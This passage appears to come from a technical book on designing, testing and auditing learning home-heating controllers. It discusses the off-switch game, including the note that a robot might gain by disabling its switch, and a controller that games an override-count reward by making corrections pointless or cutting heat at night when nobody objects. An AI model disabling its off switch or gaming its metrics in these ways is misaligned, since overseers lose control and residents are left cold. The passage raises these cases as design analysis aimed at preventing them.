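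People can correct a robot arm more directly by pushing it. Most robots that work near people give way to a push and then return to their original path. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) instead treats the push as evidence that the robot has the wrong goal.

Suppose an arm is carrying a cup too high above a table and someone pushes it down. The software estimates the whole path that the person seems to want and compares it with the planned one:

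$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\big(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\big)$$

Here $\xi_R$ is the robot's planned path, $\xi_H$ is the path inferred from the push, and $\Phi$ measures features of a path, such as its height above the table. The weights $\hat\theta$ set how much each feature counts when the robot plans a path, and $\alpha$ sets how far one push can change them. If the inferred path is lower than the planned one, the weights shift to favour low paths and the robot replans the rest of the movement.

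Ten people used both this arm and one that only gave way when pushed. With the learning arm, they pushed for less time and with less force, and the arm followed the desired path more closely. They rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 out of 7, against 1.7 for the other arm, but found it no easier to anticipate (4.7 against 4.9). One participant reported that a hard enough push sometimes made it "fall into another mode". All ten had technical backgrounds. The researchers told them which path to aim for, so the result doesn't show how well the arm would learn a person's own preference.

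A push usually changes more than the person intends. Someone who lowers the cup may tilt it as well, and the robot may learn to tilt cups. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) tried to prevent this by having the robot update only the feature that changed most. In a study with 12 people, this robot made fewer updates in the wrong direction than one that updated every feature, and its final goal was more accurate when both the height and the angle of the cup were wrong. But when only the height was wrong, it learned the correct height less accurately.

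The shared dial has the same problem. An adult who wants a warmer nursery turns it up, and the living room warms too. If the controller updated the preferred temperature for all three rooms, it would learn three preferences when the adult wanted to change only one room. Updating only the room the adult most likely meant, perhaps the coldest one in use, would reduce the unintended learning but sometimes pick the wrong room. Someone can push a robot arm again within seconds, but may not correct the heating until the following evening.

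### When a machine gains by letting itself be stopped

So far the device has accepted every correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether a learning machine has any reason to accept correction. In its simple model, a robot has a plan whose value to a person is $U$. The robot can carry out the plan at once, announce it and wait while the person decides whether to stop it, or switch itself off, which has a value of zero. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the person, but it is unsure what $U$ is.

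Suppose the heating controller plans to let the living room cool an hour early. This is worth 2 to the household if everyone is going to bed and −3 if they are staying up, and the controller estimates a 0.7 chance that they are going to bed. Acting at once has an expected value of $0.7 \times 2 - 0.3 \times 3 = 0.5$. If the controller first gives the adults a chance to stop it, and they do so only when they are staying up, the expected value is $0.7 \times 2 = 1.4$. Letting them stop it raises the expected value by 0.9 because they know whether they are staying up, while the controller has only an estimate.

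Now suppose the adults give the wrong answer with probability $e$, whichever plan would be better. The value of waiting falls to

$$1.4\,(1-e) - 0.9\,e = 1.4 - 2.3\,e$$

so waiting beats acting only if $e$ is below about 0.39. If the controller is 95% sure that it is bedtime, the same calculation gives a limit of about 0.07. A confident controller has reason to defer only to people who hardly ever make mistakes.

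Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general version for a robot whose belief about $U$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The gain from waiting, compared with the better of acting and switching off, is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(C)$$

where $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person lets a plan of value $U$ go ahead, $\pi'$ is how steeply that probability rises with the plan's value, and $P(C)$ is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the person's decisions track the value of the plan. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if interruptions came at random, like lightning.

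If the person's decision has nothing to do with the plan's value, $\pi'$ is zero and waiting never helps. In the home where one adult turns the dial far more often than the other, a controller that has come to treat the second adult's settings as noise would also assign little value to waiting for that adult's objection.

A device is sometimes right to ignore a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler a big red off switch. They add that the argument concerns the ability to judge the situation, so it would not justify taking the switch from an adult with a physical disability. A maker could apply this argument by placing the hallway button out of a small child's reach, which is safer than having the software guess who pressed it.

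The maker also cannot program in as much doubt as possible, because a heater that asked before every change would be easy to stop but of little use. In the simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less able to choose well, and the loss grew with the number of options.

The model covers a single decision, in which the person's response is the robot's only source of information about the goal. If it had other sources, a robot might do better by disabling the switch, finding out more and then deciding. A panel heater has no command for disabling its mains switch, so the maker can protect that switch through wiring alone. Overrides that pass through software are harder to protect.

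### How to get fewer overrides without pleasing anyone

Makers often judge a learned controller by how many times users override it, and Nest Labs treated untouched controls as a sign that users were satisfied. Once the number of overrides becomes part of the reward, a controller can improve its score by making overrides pointless, so that users stop trying.

Suppose that on 20 evenings in a month, the schedule sets 18 °C but an adult wants 21 °C. One controller holds each correction for 12 hours, so the adult turns the dial 20 times. A second controller returns to 18 °C after half an hour. The adult turns the dial twice an evening for three evenings, then gives up and wears a jumper. If fewer overrides count as better, the second controller scores much better, with six against 20, although it leaves the adult colder than they want to be on most of those evenings.

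A learning controller could discourage people from turning its dial without planning to. If it can vary how long it holds a setting that someone has chosen, it may learn by trial and error that short holds lead to fewer turns later. A slow response could have the same effect by convincing people that the dial is broken. The maker should therefore fix both the holding time and the response time in code that the learning process cannot change.

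Even with fixed times, the controller could lower the count by saving energy at hours when nobody will object. For example, it could warm the living room in the evening and let the nursery cool to 16.5 °C at three in the morning. The adults would be comfortable when they are near the dial and asleep when the baby is cold, so the count would fall to zero without any interference with the dial.

One remedy is to keep interruptions from affecting what the machine learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong (2016), who showed that certain learning methods can still find the best policy for a given reward if there are limits on how often interruptions occur. But a heater that learned nothing from overrides would never learn that the adult wants 21 °C. It is more practical to treat each override as evidence of the preferred temperature but leave the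 number of overrides out of the reward. The controller then loses the same number of points for a room three degrees below the requested temperature, whether the adult asked once or 20 times.

### Lights, sounds, movement and delay

People can correct a device in time only if they can tell what it is doing. In the office study of learned rules described earlier, some motion sensors gave no visible sign that they had detected anyone. Participants were unsure how far the sensors reached or how quickly they responded, and Zhang reports that the researchers often had to run small experiments with participants to explain this. A simple light that blinks when the sensor detects someone would let people run these tests themselves, and might have spared the Nest owner in Arizona from walking past his thermostat every hour.

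The light in the example home already signals too many things. If it also blinked for motion, a person passing in the hallway could mistake the blink for a fault. A maker could put a separate tiny light on each sensor, preferably where it doesn't shine on the cot.

An audible alarm reaches people who are asleep or in other rooms, but it may also wake the baby, so it is worth sounding only if it is usually right. Suppose a cold-nursery alarm goes off for a real danger once in two years and for a passing sensor error once a month. Over two years the adults get up 25 times, 24 of them for nothing. As false alarms become more common, people respond less often and more slowly, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. The adults may well have switched the alarm off before the real danger occurs.

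Waiting for confirmation can remove many false alarms, but how long a device can safely wait depends on the hazard. With the heater off and 0 °C outside, the nursery loses only about 0.15 °C in ten minutes, so the alarm can wait for ten minutes of consistent readings. A heater casing that warms by 2 °C a minute would gain 20 °C in that time, so the guard has to cut the power before the fault is confirmed. The alarm can sound once a second reading confirms it.

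Devices that move can show what they are about to do by how they move. Roboticists call a movement legible if an onlooker can tell early where it is heading. A robot vacuum cleaner might turn towards the bedroom door and pause before it sets off, even though a direct curve would be quicker. The robot-arm studies suggest that movement alone does not make a device's behaviour clear when its goal is changing. People could watch and even feel the learning arm, but still found it no more predictable than the arm that didn't learn.

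A short delay lets people act on the device's signal. A smart lock could beep for ten seconds before it unlocks, and anyone nearby could press a button to stop it. This is the waiting option in the off-switch game, and it has value only if someone is there to object. When the hallway is empty, the plan goes ahead whatever its value, so $\pi'$ is zero and the delay adds nothing. The lock must not count that silence as approval, or its confidence will grow each time nobody is home. A ten-second delay is mostly pointless for a heater, since the room's temperature hardly changes in an hour and an adult can still reverse the decision.

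### Adding a language model

An obvious solution to these problems is to let people talk to the heating. A language model could tell the controller which room a request applies to, when the hold should end and whether the request is an exception, if the maker gives the controller fields for these details. A dial and button cannot convey that much. The model could also generate a clarifying question when a request is unclear, and people would not have to remember a three-second press.

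Current models can do much of this. *SMH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark from researchers at the appliance maker Midea and several universities, tested 13 language models on 1,100 tasks in simulated homes. It checked both the model's answer and the state of the home after each task, so a model failed if it changed a device it should have left alone. The table gives each model's success rates in the test setting, of the two used, where its average was higher.

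| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single commands | 94.0% | 93.3% | 69.3% |
| Unclear requests | 92.0% | 91.3% | 72.0% |
| Remembered preferences | 86.0% | 80.0% | 57.0% |
| Scheduled or conditional rules | 64.0% | 68.7% | 21.3% |
| Average over all seven categories | 85.2% | 84.1% | 56.5% |

Newer models would probably score higher. But the models were weakest on standing rules, which is a problem for a heating system because those errors last. A wrong rule can leave the house cold one evening every week until somebody finds it, rather than just once, as a misunderstood command would. Of the three models, only Qwen3.5-4B is small enough to run easily on a box in the home. A household using a larger model needs a fallback for when the internet connection fails, which the dial already provides.

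Language also doesn't help people who aren't talking. The adults sleep for a third of the day, including the hours when the nursery is most likely to get cold. The baby can cry, but nobody can tell from a cry alone whether the baby is cold or hungry. A guest may not know that the heating takes spoken requests, may speak another language, or may not want a microphone to record the conversation. For all of them, the controller still has to work from sensors, defaults and limits.

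Someone also has to check that the model's explanations match what the controller did. Suppose the assistant reports that the nursery heater went off at three because the room had reached 19 °C. An engineer can take the recorded inputs from that moment, change the temperature to 18 °C and run the controller again. If it still switches the heater off, something other than the temperature reaching 19 °C was the cause. Perhaps the controller had classified the room as empty. In that case, an adult who believed the assistant would turn the dial up, and the controller would still treat the nursery as empty the next night.

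## Testing before release and after every update

An engineer can find out why a heater switched off by replaying one recorded decision. But before a maker sells the heater, someone has to test it in many more situations than any log contains, and repeat those tests whenever the software changes.

### From a simulated home to the whole fleet

Makers usually begin with the tests that are cheapest and cannot hurt anyone.

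| Stage | What runs | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The controller's software in a simulated home | Wrong goals, conflicting rules, rare combinations of weather and faults | Anything the simulated home leaves out |
| Real electronics | The hallway box, wired to a computer that imitates the sensors and heaters | Slow responses, full memory, bad restarts after a power cut | Whether real rooms and panels warm up as the computer assumes |
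| Laboratory room | The whole system, beside a chamber that engineers can chill | Badly placed sensors, a blanket over the panel | How families behave |
| A few homes | The whole system, with volunteers | Confusing controls, guests, pets, poor broadband | Rare failures, and households unlike the volunteers |
| The fleet | Every device sold | Rare failures and unusual homes | Discomfort that nobody reports |

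Engineers call the second stage hardware-in-the-loop testing. It usually runs in real time, so testing one night of operation takes a night, while a simulation can run thousands of nights in an hour.

Testing would reveal the causes of the three cold nurseries at different stages. A simulation with closed doors would expose the problem with aiming for a 19 °C average, but only if someone had written a rule about the nursery. The problem with the sensor above the heater would probably go unnoticed until the test in the laboratory room, because a simulation normally gives each room a single temperature. The misreading of the week at the grandparents' home might show up in the pilot homes, but only if one of the families went away.

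Engineers should also use results from later stages to correct the earlier ones. If the casing warms faster under a blanket in the laboratory than it did in the simulation, they have to change the simulation and repeat its tests.

### Searching for the night that breaks a rule

Falsification is a search for conditions under which a system breaks a stated rule. The engineer supplies a simulation, the rule, and a range for everything the test may vary, such as weather, occupancy and sensor faults. An optimiser chooses some conditions, runs the simulation and computes the robustness score, which is negative if the system broke the rule. It then keeps trying conditions likely to score lower until a score falls below zero or time runs out.

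One rule, for example, is that the nursery stays at 16 °C or above all night. In this simulation, the scheduler turns the heater on at 18 °C if it detects motion and stops heating if it detects none. The guard turns the heater on when its own sensor reads 16.5 °C. In both cases, the panel takes ten minutes to warm up. The optimiser can choose an outdoor temperature down to −6 °C, whether there is motion, and an error of up to half a degree in the guard's sensor.

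| Simulation | Outdoors | Motion in the nursery | Guard's sensor | Lowest temperature | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 °C | Yes | Exact | 17.9 °C | +1.9 |
| 2 | −6 °C | Yes | Exact | 17.8 °C | +1.8 |
| 3 | −6 °C | Yes | Reads 0.5 °C high | 17.8 °C | +1.8 |
| 4 | −6 °C | No | Exact | 16.3 °C | +0.3 |
| 5 | −6 °C | No | Reads 0.5 °C high | 15.8 °C | −0.2 |

In the third simulation, the sensor error makes no difference because the scheduler keeps the room too warm for the guard to act. In the fifth, the scheduler has stopped heating the room while a baby sleeps. When the guard's sensor reads 16.5 °C, the room is already at 16.0 °C, and it loses another 0.2 °C while the panel warms up. An engineer who tested the still room and the sensor error separately would have found no violation. Setting the guard's threshold to 17 °C raises the last score to +0.3, but the engineer then has to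 run the search again because the change may have broken another rule.

The ranges searched matter as much as the optimiser. If the outdoor temperature could fall to −15 °C, the search would go straight to the coldest conditions, because the heater is too weak to hold 16 °C in them. That failure reflects a real limit of the product, but the search could keep returning it and never find the sensor error.

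Researchers have applied falsification to heating, though not often. *S-TaLiRo* (Annapureddy, Liu and colleagues) describes an early tool and tests it on a standard problem with ten rooms and only four heaters. The rooms started at 17 to 18 degrees, and each had its own minimum, between 13 and 14.5 degrees. The search found a set of starting temperatures and an input signal that took a room 0.429 degrees below its minimum. When the tool finds no violation, it reports the run with the lowest score, so an engineer can at least see where the margin is thinnest.

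Most published results concern vehicles. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly competition in which each tool gets ten attempts to find a violation of each rule, with at most 1,500 simulations per attempt. The systems include a car's gearbox, an aircraft's collision avoidance and a pacemaker, but no building. An independent check could not confirm some of the reported violations, partly because one tool does not examine what happens between its sampling points. A heating test that read the temperature once an hour could likewise miss a short dip.

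One of the gearbox rules requires the car's speed to stay at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds. Random testing never broke this rule in ten attempts, which totalled 15,000 simulations. In *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026) gave the same problem to a language model, which proposed an input that broke the rule in its first simulation in all ten attempts. In their worked example, opening the throttle fully at the start and releasing it later gives a peak speed of 119.6 and a score of +0.42. Keeping it open throughout gives a score of −0.21, and a negative score means the rule was broken. The language model had an advantage over random testing because its instructions named the inputs "throttle" and "brake". When the researchers hid the names and the rule from a smaller model, it needed 25.2 simulations on average, compared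 with 1.4 when it had them, and failed in one of ten attempts.

The language model beat the best competition tools of 2025 on 12 of 21 rules and tied on two. But it found no violations of four rules that another tool, FReaK, broke in every attempt. The language model was limited to 100 simulations rather than 1,500, but that probably doesn't explain the difference, because FReaK needed an average of 45.1 or fewer for each of the four. Two of these rules concern gears, where the score stays flat over many different inputs and gives the search no direction. The heating score also has flat stretches, as the third simulation shows.

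Language models may still suit heating, because "outdoor temperature" and "motion in the nursery" are informative names. But the strongest language model took about 82 seconds for each step of the gearbox search, while a simple model of a room can simulate a night in a fraction of a second. An ordinary optimiser could therefore test a panel heater on many thousands of simulated nights in the time the language model took to suggest a hundred tests. With either method, a search that finds no violation doesn't prove that none exists.

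### Simulated occupants

The search above represented the family only as motion or no motion. Testing how the controller handles dial turns, open windows and guests requires simulated occupants. The simplest kind follows a rule, such as turning up the dial with some probability when the room falls below 18 °C. Some real people do roughly that, but others turn the dial with no regular link to the temperature.

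Researchers have recently tried language models instead. *Negotiating Comfort* (2025) simulates residents who request temperatures from a shared central heating system. Each step lasts a whole day, so the simulation cannot show a resident turning up the heat during the night. In *Simulating the Resident*, Jüttner and Buchmann (2026) had a model write a story about a winter morning for Alice, who works from home, and Bob, who leaves for the office by 08:30. Their software converts the story into timed commands for eight devices, which real hardware can carry out. Bob believably turned up the thermostat when he woke, but they say they have not yet established whether such characters can be as irregular, inconsistent or forgetful as real residents.

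In *From Ideal to Real*, Li, Ban and colleagues (2026) looked for rule violations by simulating one room with ten rules and real weather from 2018 to 2023, and having a language model choose every half-hour which devices to switch. Four of the rules were broken without a model, and adding one made violations of all ten more likely. Li and colleagues attribute this to the unpredictability of human decisions, which they think the models reproduce. They did not compare the models with real residents, and the models (Vicuna and Llama 2) were old and fairly weak. One worked example in the instructions gives the room's temperature as 0 °C in one sentence and 16 °C in another, so some of the violations may be arithmetic mistakes that no resident would make.

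The rules in that test need checking as well. The written description of one rule requires the heater to be off when the room is warm and nobody is home, but its formula requires the heater to be off when either condition is true. Under the formula, heating an empty house to protect it from frost would be a violation.

In *Empirical Grounding Improves the Realism of LLM Agents Simulating Human Behavior*, Xia, Kuang and Hu (2026) compared simulated people with real ones. On normal days, the daily routines of plain language-model agents had an average correlation of 0.528 with American time-use records, where 1 would be a perfect match. These agents spent much of the day on biological needs and hardly worked. Agents given demographic and time-use data reached 0.912, but this score partly measures whether they kept to the routines they had been given.

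In a harder test, the researchers compared the agents with a separate household survey they had kept back, covering a heatwave in Philadelphia in July 2024. The plain agents changed their behaviour only 20.6% as much as real people did, and the better-informed agents 46.4% as much. This is a serious weakness for testing heating and cooling, because extreme weather strains the equipment most. A simulated family that changes its behaviour too little would make the controller look better than it is.

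Simulated people may also fit stereotypes too closely. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen (2026) compared four language models with real survey answers and found that the models greatly overstate how well identity predicts attitudes. For example, a simulated pensioner might always want the room warm, and a maker who relied on such simulations could build that stereotype into the device's default settings.

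Simulated occupants are therefore more useful for finding faults than for estimating how often those faults occur. If a simulated resident opens a window and the heater then runs all night, the fault is in the controller, however oddly the resident behaves. But finding this problem in one of a thousand simulated families doesn't show that one in a thousand real families will have it.

### How many hours without a failure

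To estimate how often a device fails, the maker has to count hours in real homes. Suppose dangerous failures happen at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance of seeing none in $n$ hours is $e^{-\lambda n}$, and this falls to 5% when

$$\lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the true rate were higher than $3/n$, a clean record would be less than 5% likely, so statisticians call $3/n$ the 95% upper bound on the rate.

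| Test without a failure | Total hours | Upper bound, for one home |
|---|---|---|
| 100 homes for 300 hours each | 30,000 | One failure every 14 months |
| 10,000 homes for 300 hours each | 3 million | One failure every 114 years |
| 10,000 homes for 34 years | 3 billion | One failure every 114,000 years |

The middle row supports a claim of at most one failure per million hours, the boundary between the two lowest safety integrity levels. A single failure during the test raises the required test time from 3 million hours to about 4.7 million. The first row is closer to the amount of testing a pilot can do, but even if that test finds no failures, every home could still have a dangerous failure almost once a year.

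The calculation also assumes that the test hours resemble the hours in which people will use the device. Three hundred hours is twelve and a half days. If those days are in July, the nursery heater hardly runs, and a fault that lets the room get too cold has no chance to appear. Even three million such hours provide almost no evidence of how the heater will behave in January. A winter test can miss the fault too, because 10,000 homes in one region share the same weather and may all have a mild fortnight.

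The gearbox shows how misleading a mismatch can be. By the same formula, 15,000 random simulations without a violation put the upper bound at one violation in 5,000. That estimate is fair for drivers who press the pedals at random, but a driver who holds the throttle open breaks the rule every time.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing cannot establish very low failure rates, such as one failure in a billion hours, because the test would take far too long. Statistical models that extrapolate from the faults engineers have already fixed don't shorten the test enough. Running several versions of the software side by side doesn't either, because the benefit depends on the versions failing independently, and confirming that would take an equally impractical amount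 of testing.

A panel heater has an easier target than an airliner, and its guard makes testing more manageable. The earlier calculation assumed that once in ten years the scheduler issues a command that would overheat the nursery, and that the guard fails one time in a hundred when it has to act. A laboratory can support the figure for guard failures by triggering the guard 300 times without a failure. The figure for the scheduler needs about 263,000 hours without such a command, which 1,000 homes can supply in 11 days of suitable weather. However, Butler and Finelli's objection applies to multiplying the two figures, which is valid only if the guard is no more likely to fail on nights when the scheduler does. Engineers have to support that assumption by examining the design, for example by checking that the guard and scheduler don't share a sensor.

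### Whether the device did what people wanted

A controller can pass every test and still heat the home in a way that nobody likes, because the tests cover only the rules someone wrote. To check for preferences that no rule covers, testers can hold back some days from the controller's training data, have it choose temperatures for those days, and ask the residents to judge its choices. For example, a tester might ask whether 19 °C in the living room at nine on Tuesday evening would have been too warm, too cool or about right.

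The testers should hold back whole weeks of data for the test. If they picked days at random, a guest's visit could fall partly in the training data and partly in the test, and the controller would score well for having learned the guest's preferences. They should also ask about hours chosen at random, including hours when nobody touched the dial. Waiting for complaints would give them too few answers, as it did in the Indiana trial.

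Suppose two adults give 200 judgements and approve of 80% of the controller's choices, while a plain schedule would have got 76%. With that many judgements, the margin of error is five or six percentage points either way, so the controller may be no better than the schedule. The average can also hide a disagreement. If one adult gave 160 of the judgements and approved of 90%, and the other gave 40 and approved of 40%, the total would still be 80%. Testers need a separate result for each person, as well as a temperature rule for the baby, who cannot answer.

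Later judgements also have a weakness, because the residents have to imagine the temperatures the controller would have chosen. On the held-out days they lived with the temperatures their old heating produced. Running the controller in the pilot homes and asking the residents there the same questions can partly make up for this.

### Devices that keep learning

These results apply only to the version the maker tested. A controller that retrains itself every night runs untested software the next day. Even if the maker does the retraining, a test may not finish before the next update. Ten thousand homes need twelve and a half days to accumulate 3 million hours, so weekly updates would replace each version before its test was complete.

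The most cautious solution is to freeze the model. Devices collect data, but only the maker trains on it, and every home runs the same tested version until the next release. This makes testing simpler, but a heater may take months to adapt to a new baby.

A compromise is to freeze the model's structure and let the controller adjust a few numbers for each home within fixed limits. It might learn an evening temperature between 17 and 22 °C and a warm-up time between 0 and 90 minutes, and change the temperature by no more than half a degree a week. With five such numbers there are $2^5 = 32$ combinations of extreme values, which an engineer can easily simulate. But the worst combination may lie between the extremes, so the optimiser should vary these numbers along with the weather and the faults.

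Before a new version controls anything, the maker can run it in shadow mode, where it calculates commands while the old version still switches the heaters. Comparing the two sets of commands reveals sudden changes, such as a new version that would have left the nursery unheated. The comparison doesn't show how people would react to the new version, because they are still living with the old version's temperatures.

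The maker can then release the update in stages. Suppose the update has a fault that would affect one home in 200 each week. If the maker sends it to 1,000 of its 100,000 homes, it should expect five failures in the first week, and the chance of seeing at least one is over 99%. Sending it to everyone at once would cause about 500 failures. The first homes should be a random sample that includes cold and badly insulated ones. The maker can compare how often the guard acts in updated homes and in the others over the same days, so that it doesn't mistake the effects of a cold snap for a software fault.

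A staged release helps only if the maker can undo it. Each controller should keep its previous version and return to it automatically if the new one fails its start-up checks, even when the broadband is down. It should also keep a copy of what it had learned before the update. Otherwise, a faulty version could wrongly learn that the family likes 17 °C, and the restored software would keep the room at that temperature.

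### Agreeing on changes in advance

Medical devices have the most developed system for approving software that will change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many of them before sale, and a significant change can require a new application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets the maker of an AI-enabled device include a plan for future changes in the original application. The plan describes the changes, how the maker will develop, validate and introduce them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA has reviewed the plan, the maker can introduce those changes without a new application for each one.

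A plan for the heating controller might look like this.

| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Modification | Retrain the occupancy model on data from more homes, with the same sensors and the same outputs |
| Method | Test on 500 held-out nights with a sleeping baby, repeat the falsification search, release to 1% and then 10% of homes, and return to the old version if the guard acts more often |
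| Effects | If the new model overlooks more babies, the guard has to heat the nursery more often and its switch wears out sooner |

Adding a camera or changing the 16 °C limit would fall outside this plan and need a new review. The FDA doesn't review panel heaters, but a maker could agree on a similar plan with its test laboratory. Stating in the plan how many babies a new model may fail to detect would also discourage the maker from choosing a pass mark after seeing the results.

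The FDA's final guidance covers all three of the agency's main routes to market, including the one for high-risk devices. It also sets out which modifications still require a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Knobbe Martens, a law firm, notes that FDA guidance doesn't create legally enforceable duties. Other countries may adopt similar plans. An international forum of medical device regulators has finalised a document on how agencies can do so, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

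For cars, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) also includes updates in the safety work, with a clause on retraining, revalidation, reapproval and redeployment.

These plans work best when the maker can describe a change precisely and measure its effect, as with an occupancy model that has only two possible outputs. Generative AI, which can produce open-ended text, is harder to fit into such plans. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, and asked for comments on how to evaluate these devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

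## Auditing a device after it is sold

Testing before release cannot cover every home, so some owners will find faults that the maker missed. Suppose an adult in the example home gets up at 03:05, finds the nursery at 17.4 °C although the dial is at 19, and complains. The runtime guard did not act because the temperature was still within the guard's limits. To find out why the heater was off, the maker or an outside auditor needs a record of what the controller did, or a way to investigate without one.

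### A record that lets someone repeat the decision

Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder to continuously store their sensor readings and internal status. They argued that it would be critical to discovering how and why a robot caused an accident. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) predicted that such a recorder would let an investigator discover exactly why a robot had made a wrong decision. This is too optimistic for a neural network, because its internal state is a long list of numbers that nobody can read as a reason. But an engineer who has the numbers needed to rerun a decision can change one input at a time and see which change reverses it.

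*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) counts a decision as reconstructable only if the log contains the action, the alternatives and the reason for preferring that action. For the nursery, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry for 03:05 | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 03:05:00, clock last corrected at midnight | Which schedule and tariff applied |
| Sensor values | Main sensor 17.4 °C, guard's sensor 17.3 °C, no motion for 140 minutes | Whether the sensors agree |
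| Estimate | Probability that someone is in the room: 0.08 | Whether the controller misread the room |
| Goal | 19 °C when occupied | Whether it had the right target |
| Versions | Occupancy model 4.2, and this home's learned numbers | Which software to run again |
| Candidate actions | Heat: −0.30. Stay off: −0.13 | How close the decision was |
| Chosen action | Stay off | Whether it chose the better score |
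| Guard | No intervention | Whether something replaced the command |
| Power measured at the panel | 0 watts | Whether the heater obeyed |
| Last override | 21:40, dial from 18 to 19 °C | Whether a correction got lost |

In this example, leaving the heater off loses the controller one point for each degree below 19 °C, multiplied by the probability that someone is in the room. Turning it on loses 0.30 points for the electricity used. The room was 1.6 °C below 19 °C and the occupancy model put the probability at 0.08, so staying off lost $0.08 \times 1.6 \approx 0.13$ points, less than heating would have. The controller would have heated the room if the probability had been above $0.30/1.6 \approx 0.19$. The sensors and the heater worked, so the fault lies in the occupancy model, which gave too low a probability when a baby was asleep in the room.

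Other causes would leave different entries in the log. If the main sensor hung above the heater, it might read 19.2 °C while the guard's sensor read 17.3 °C. If the controller had learned the wrong preference, the target would be 17 °C. If the maker had set it to hold an average, the scores would depend on the living room temperature. An auditor could not tell these cases apart from a log that recorded only a turn of the dial at 03:05.

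Rerunning a decision requires the readings from that moment and the device's estimate, which depends on earlier readings and commands. The device therefore has to store either the estimate or everything that went into it, and the maker has to keep every version of the model it has released. An auditor can then test the record by rerunning a random sample of decisions. If the same inputs produce a different command, the record is incomplete or somebody has altered it.

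*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out a draft open standard for data recorders in social robots. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so recording cannot change what the robot does, and new entries overwrite the oldest ones when the memory is full. Recording the robot's decision and the reason for it is optional, and the draft has no field for the actions the robot rejected, although makers may define extra fields. The checksum is non-cryptographic, so it catches accidental damage, but somebody who edits an entry can recompute it. A record that a household might use against the maker needs stronger protection, such as a cryptographic fingerprint that the device sends to an outside body every day.

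A recorder also has to mark what it failed to record. For *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024), volunteers staged two warehouse accidents in a laboratory, and other volunteers investigated them using interviews and a log of 12 values a second. In one accident, a man wearing an exoskeleton fell while lifting a box. Every value in the log dropped to zero when he fell, so the investigators were confident that the exoskeleton had lost power. In the other, a co-worker fell during a scuffle and accused the wearer of pushing him. The log showed no arm movement, but a fault had kept the muscle sensors' readings out of it, so the investigators could not clear the wearer with any confidence. Zero can also be a real reading, such as an outdoor temperature in a heating log, so a device should write "no reading" when it has none.

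There is still little evidence that full decision records work in practice. Temel tested a recorder on 500 decisions by a simulated warehouse robot and reports that 98.1% could be reconstructed. The simulation used preset failure rates for parts of the record, so the result mostly reflects those rates. The paper also reports 23 incomplete records, which would make the figure 95.4%.

### How much the heating would have to store

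At one decision every five minutes, the controller makes 288 decisions a day and 105,120 a year. Three heaters that can each be on or off give eight possible commands, and a score for each takes 32 bytes. With the temperatures, motion readings, versions and the rest, 200 bytes per decision is a reasonable allowance:

$$200 \times 288 \times 365 \approx 21 \text{ million bytes a year}$$

That is 21 megabytes, about as much as a few photographs. Temel's robot needs 2 to 5 kilobytes per decision, because it records every object it detects. If the heating's records were that large, they would fill 210 to 526 megabytes a year, which still fits easily on a cheap memory card. But the robot makes ten decisions a second, so it records as many in a day as the heating does in eight years.

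Entries five minutes apart can miss some events. A casing that warms by 2 °C a minute gains 10 °C between two entries, and the guard may act in that time. The draft standard uses different recording rates for different data, for example every two seconds for wheel movements, every ten for camera images, and whenever they come for a user's commands. The heating could write an extra entry whenever the guard acts or someone turns the dial, and include the casing temperatures from the minutes before and after. Twenty such entries a day of one kilobyte each would add about 7 megabytes a year.

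Storage does not limit how far back a heating record can go. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020), an aircraft recorder typically keeps the last 17 to 25 hours and a car's recorder as little as 30 seconds. That is enough to investigate a crash, which people notice at once, but a household may not notice a heating fault until the bill arrives.

### What the record reveals about the household

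Anyone who reads a month of this record can tell when the adults get up, how often the baby wakes, which weekends the home is empty and how cold the family lets it get. That would be useful to a burglar, and perhaps to a landlord or an insurer. But the most likely misuse is probably within the home, where an adult who holds the only account can check when the other came in.

The maker can reduce the risk by keeping the detailed record in the hallway box and having each entry deleted after, say, 60 days, which leaves time to complain after a monthly bill. The maker needs only weekly counts, such as how often the guard acted, to compare software versions. When the guard acts, the device can lock the record of the two days around the event so that nothing overwrites it, and an adult should be able to do the same after a bad night.

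Sixty days of records are not enough to trace one kind of fault. A preference that the controller wrongly learned in October may matter only in January, when the records of the dial turns that caused it have been deleted. The device should therefore keep a separate list of changes to its learned numbers for several years, with entries like "12 October, nursery at night from 19 to 17 °C, after seven dial turns". The list takes almost no space and reveals far less than the motion readings do.

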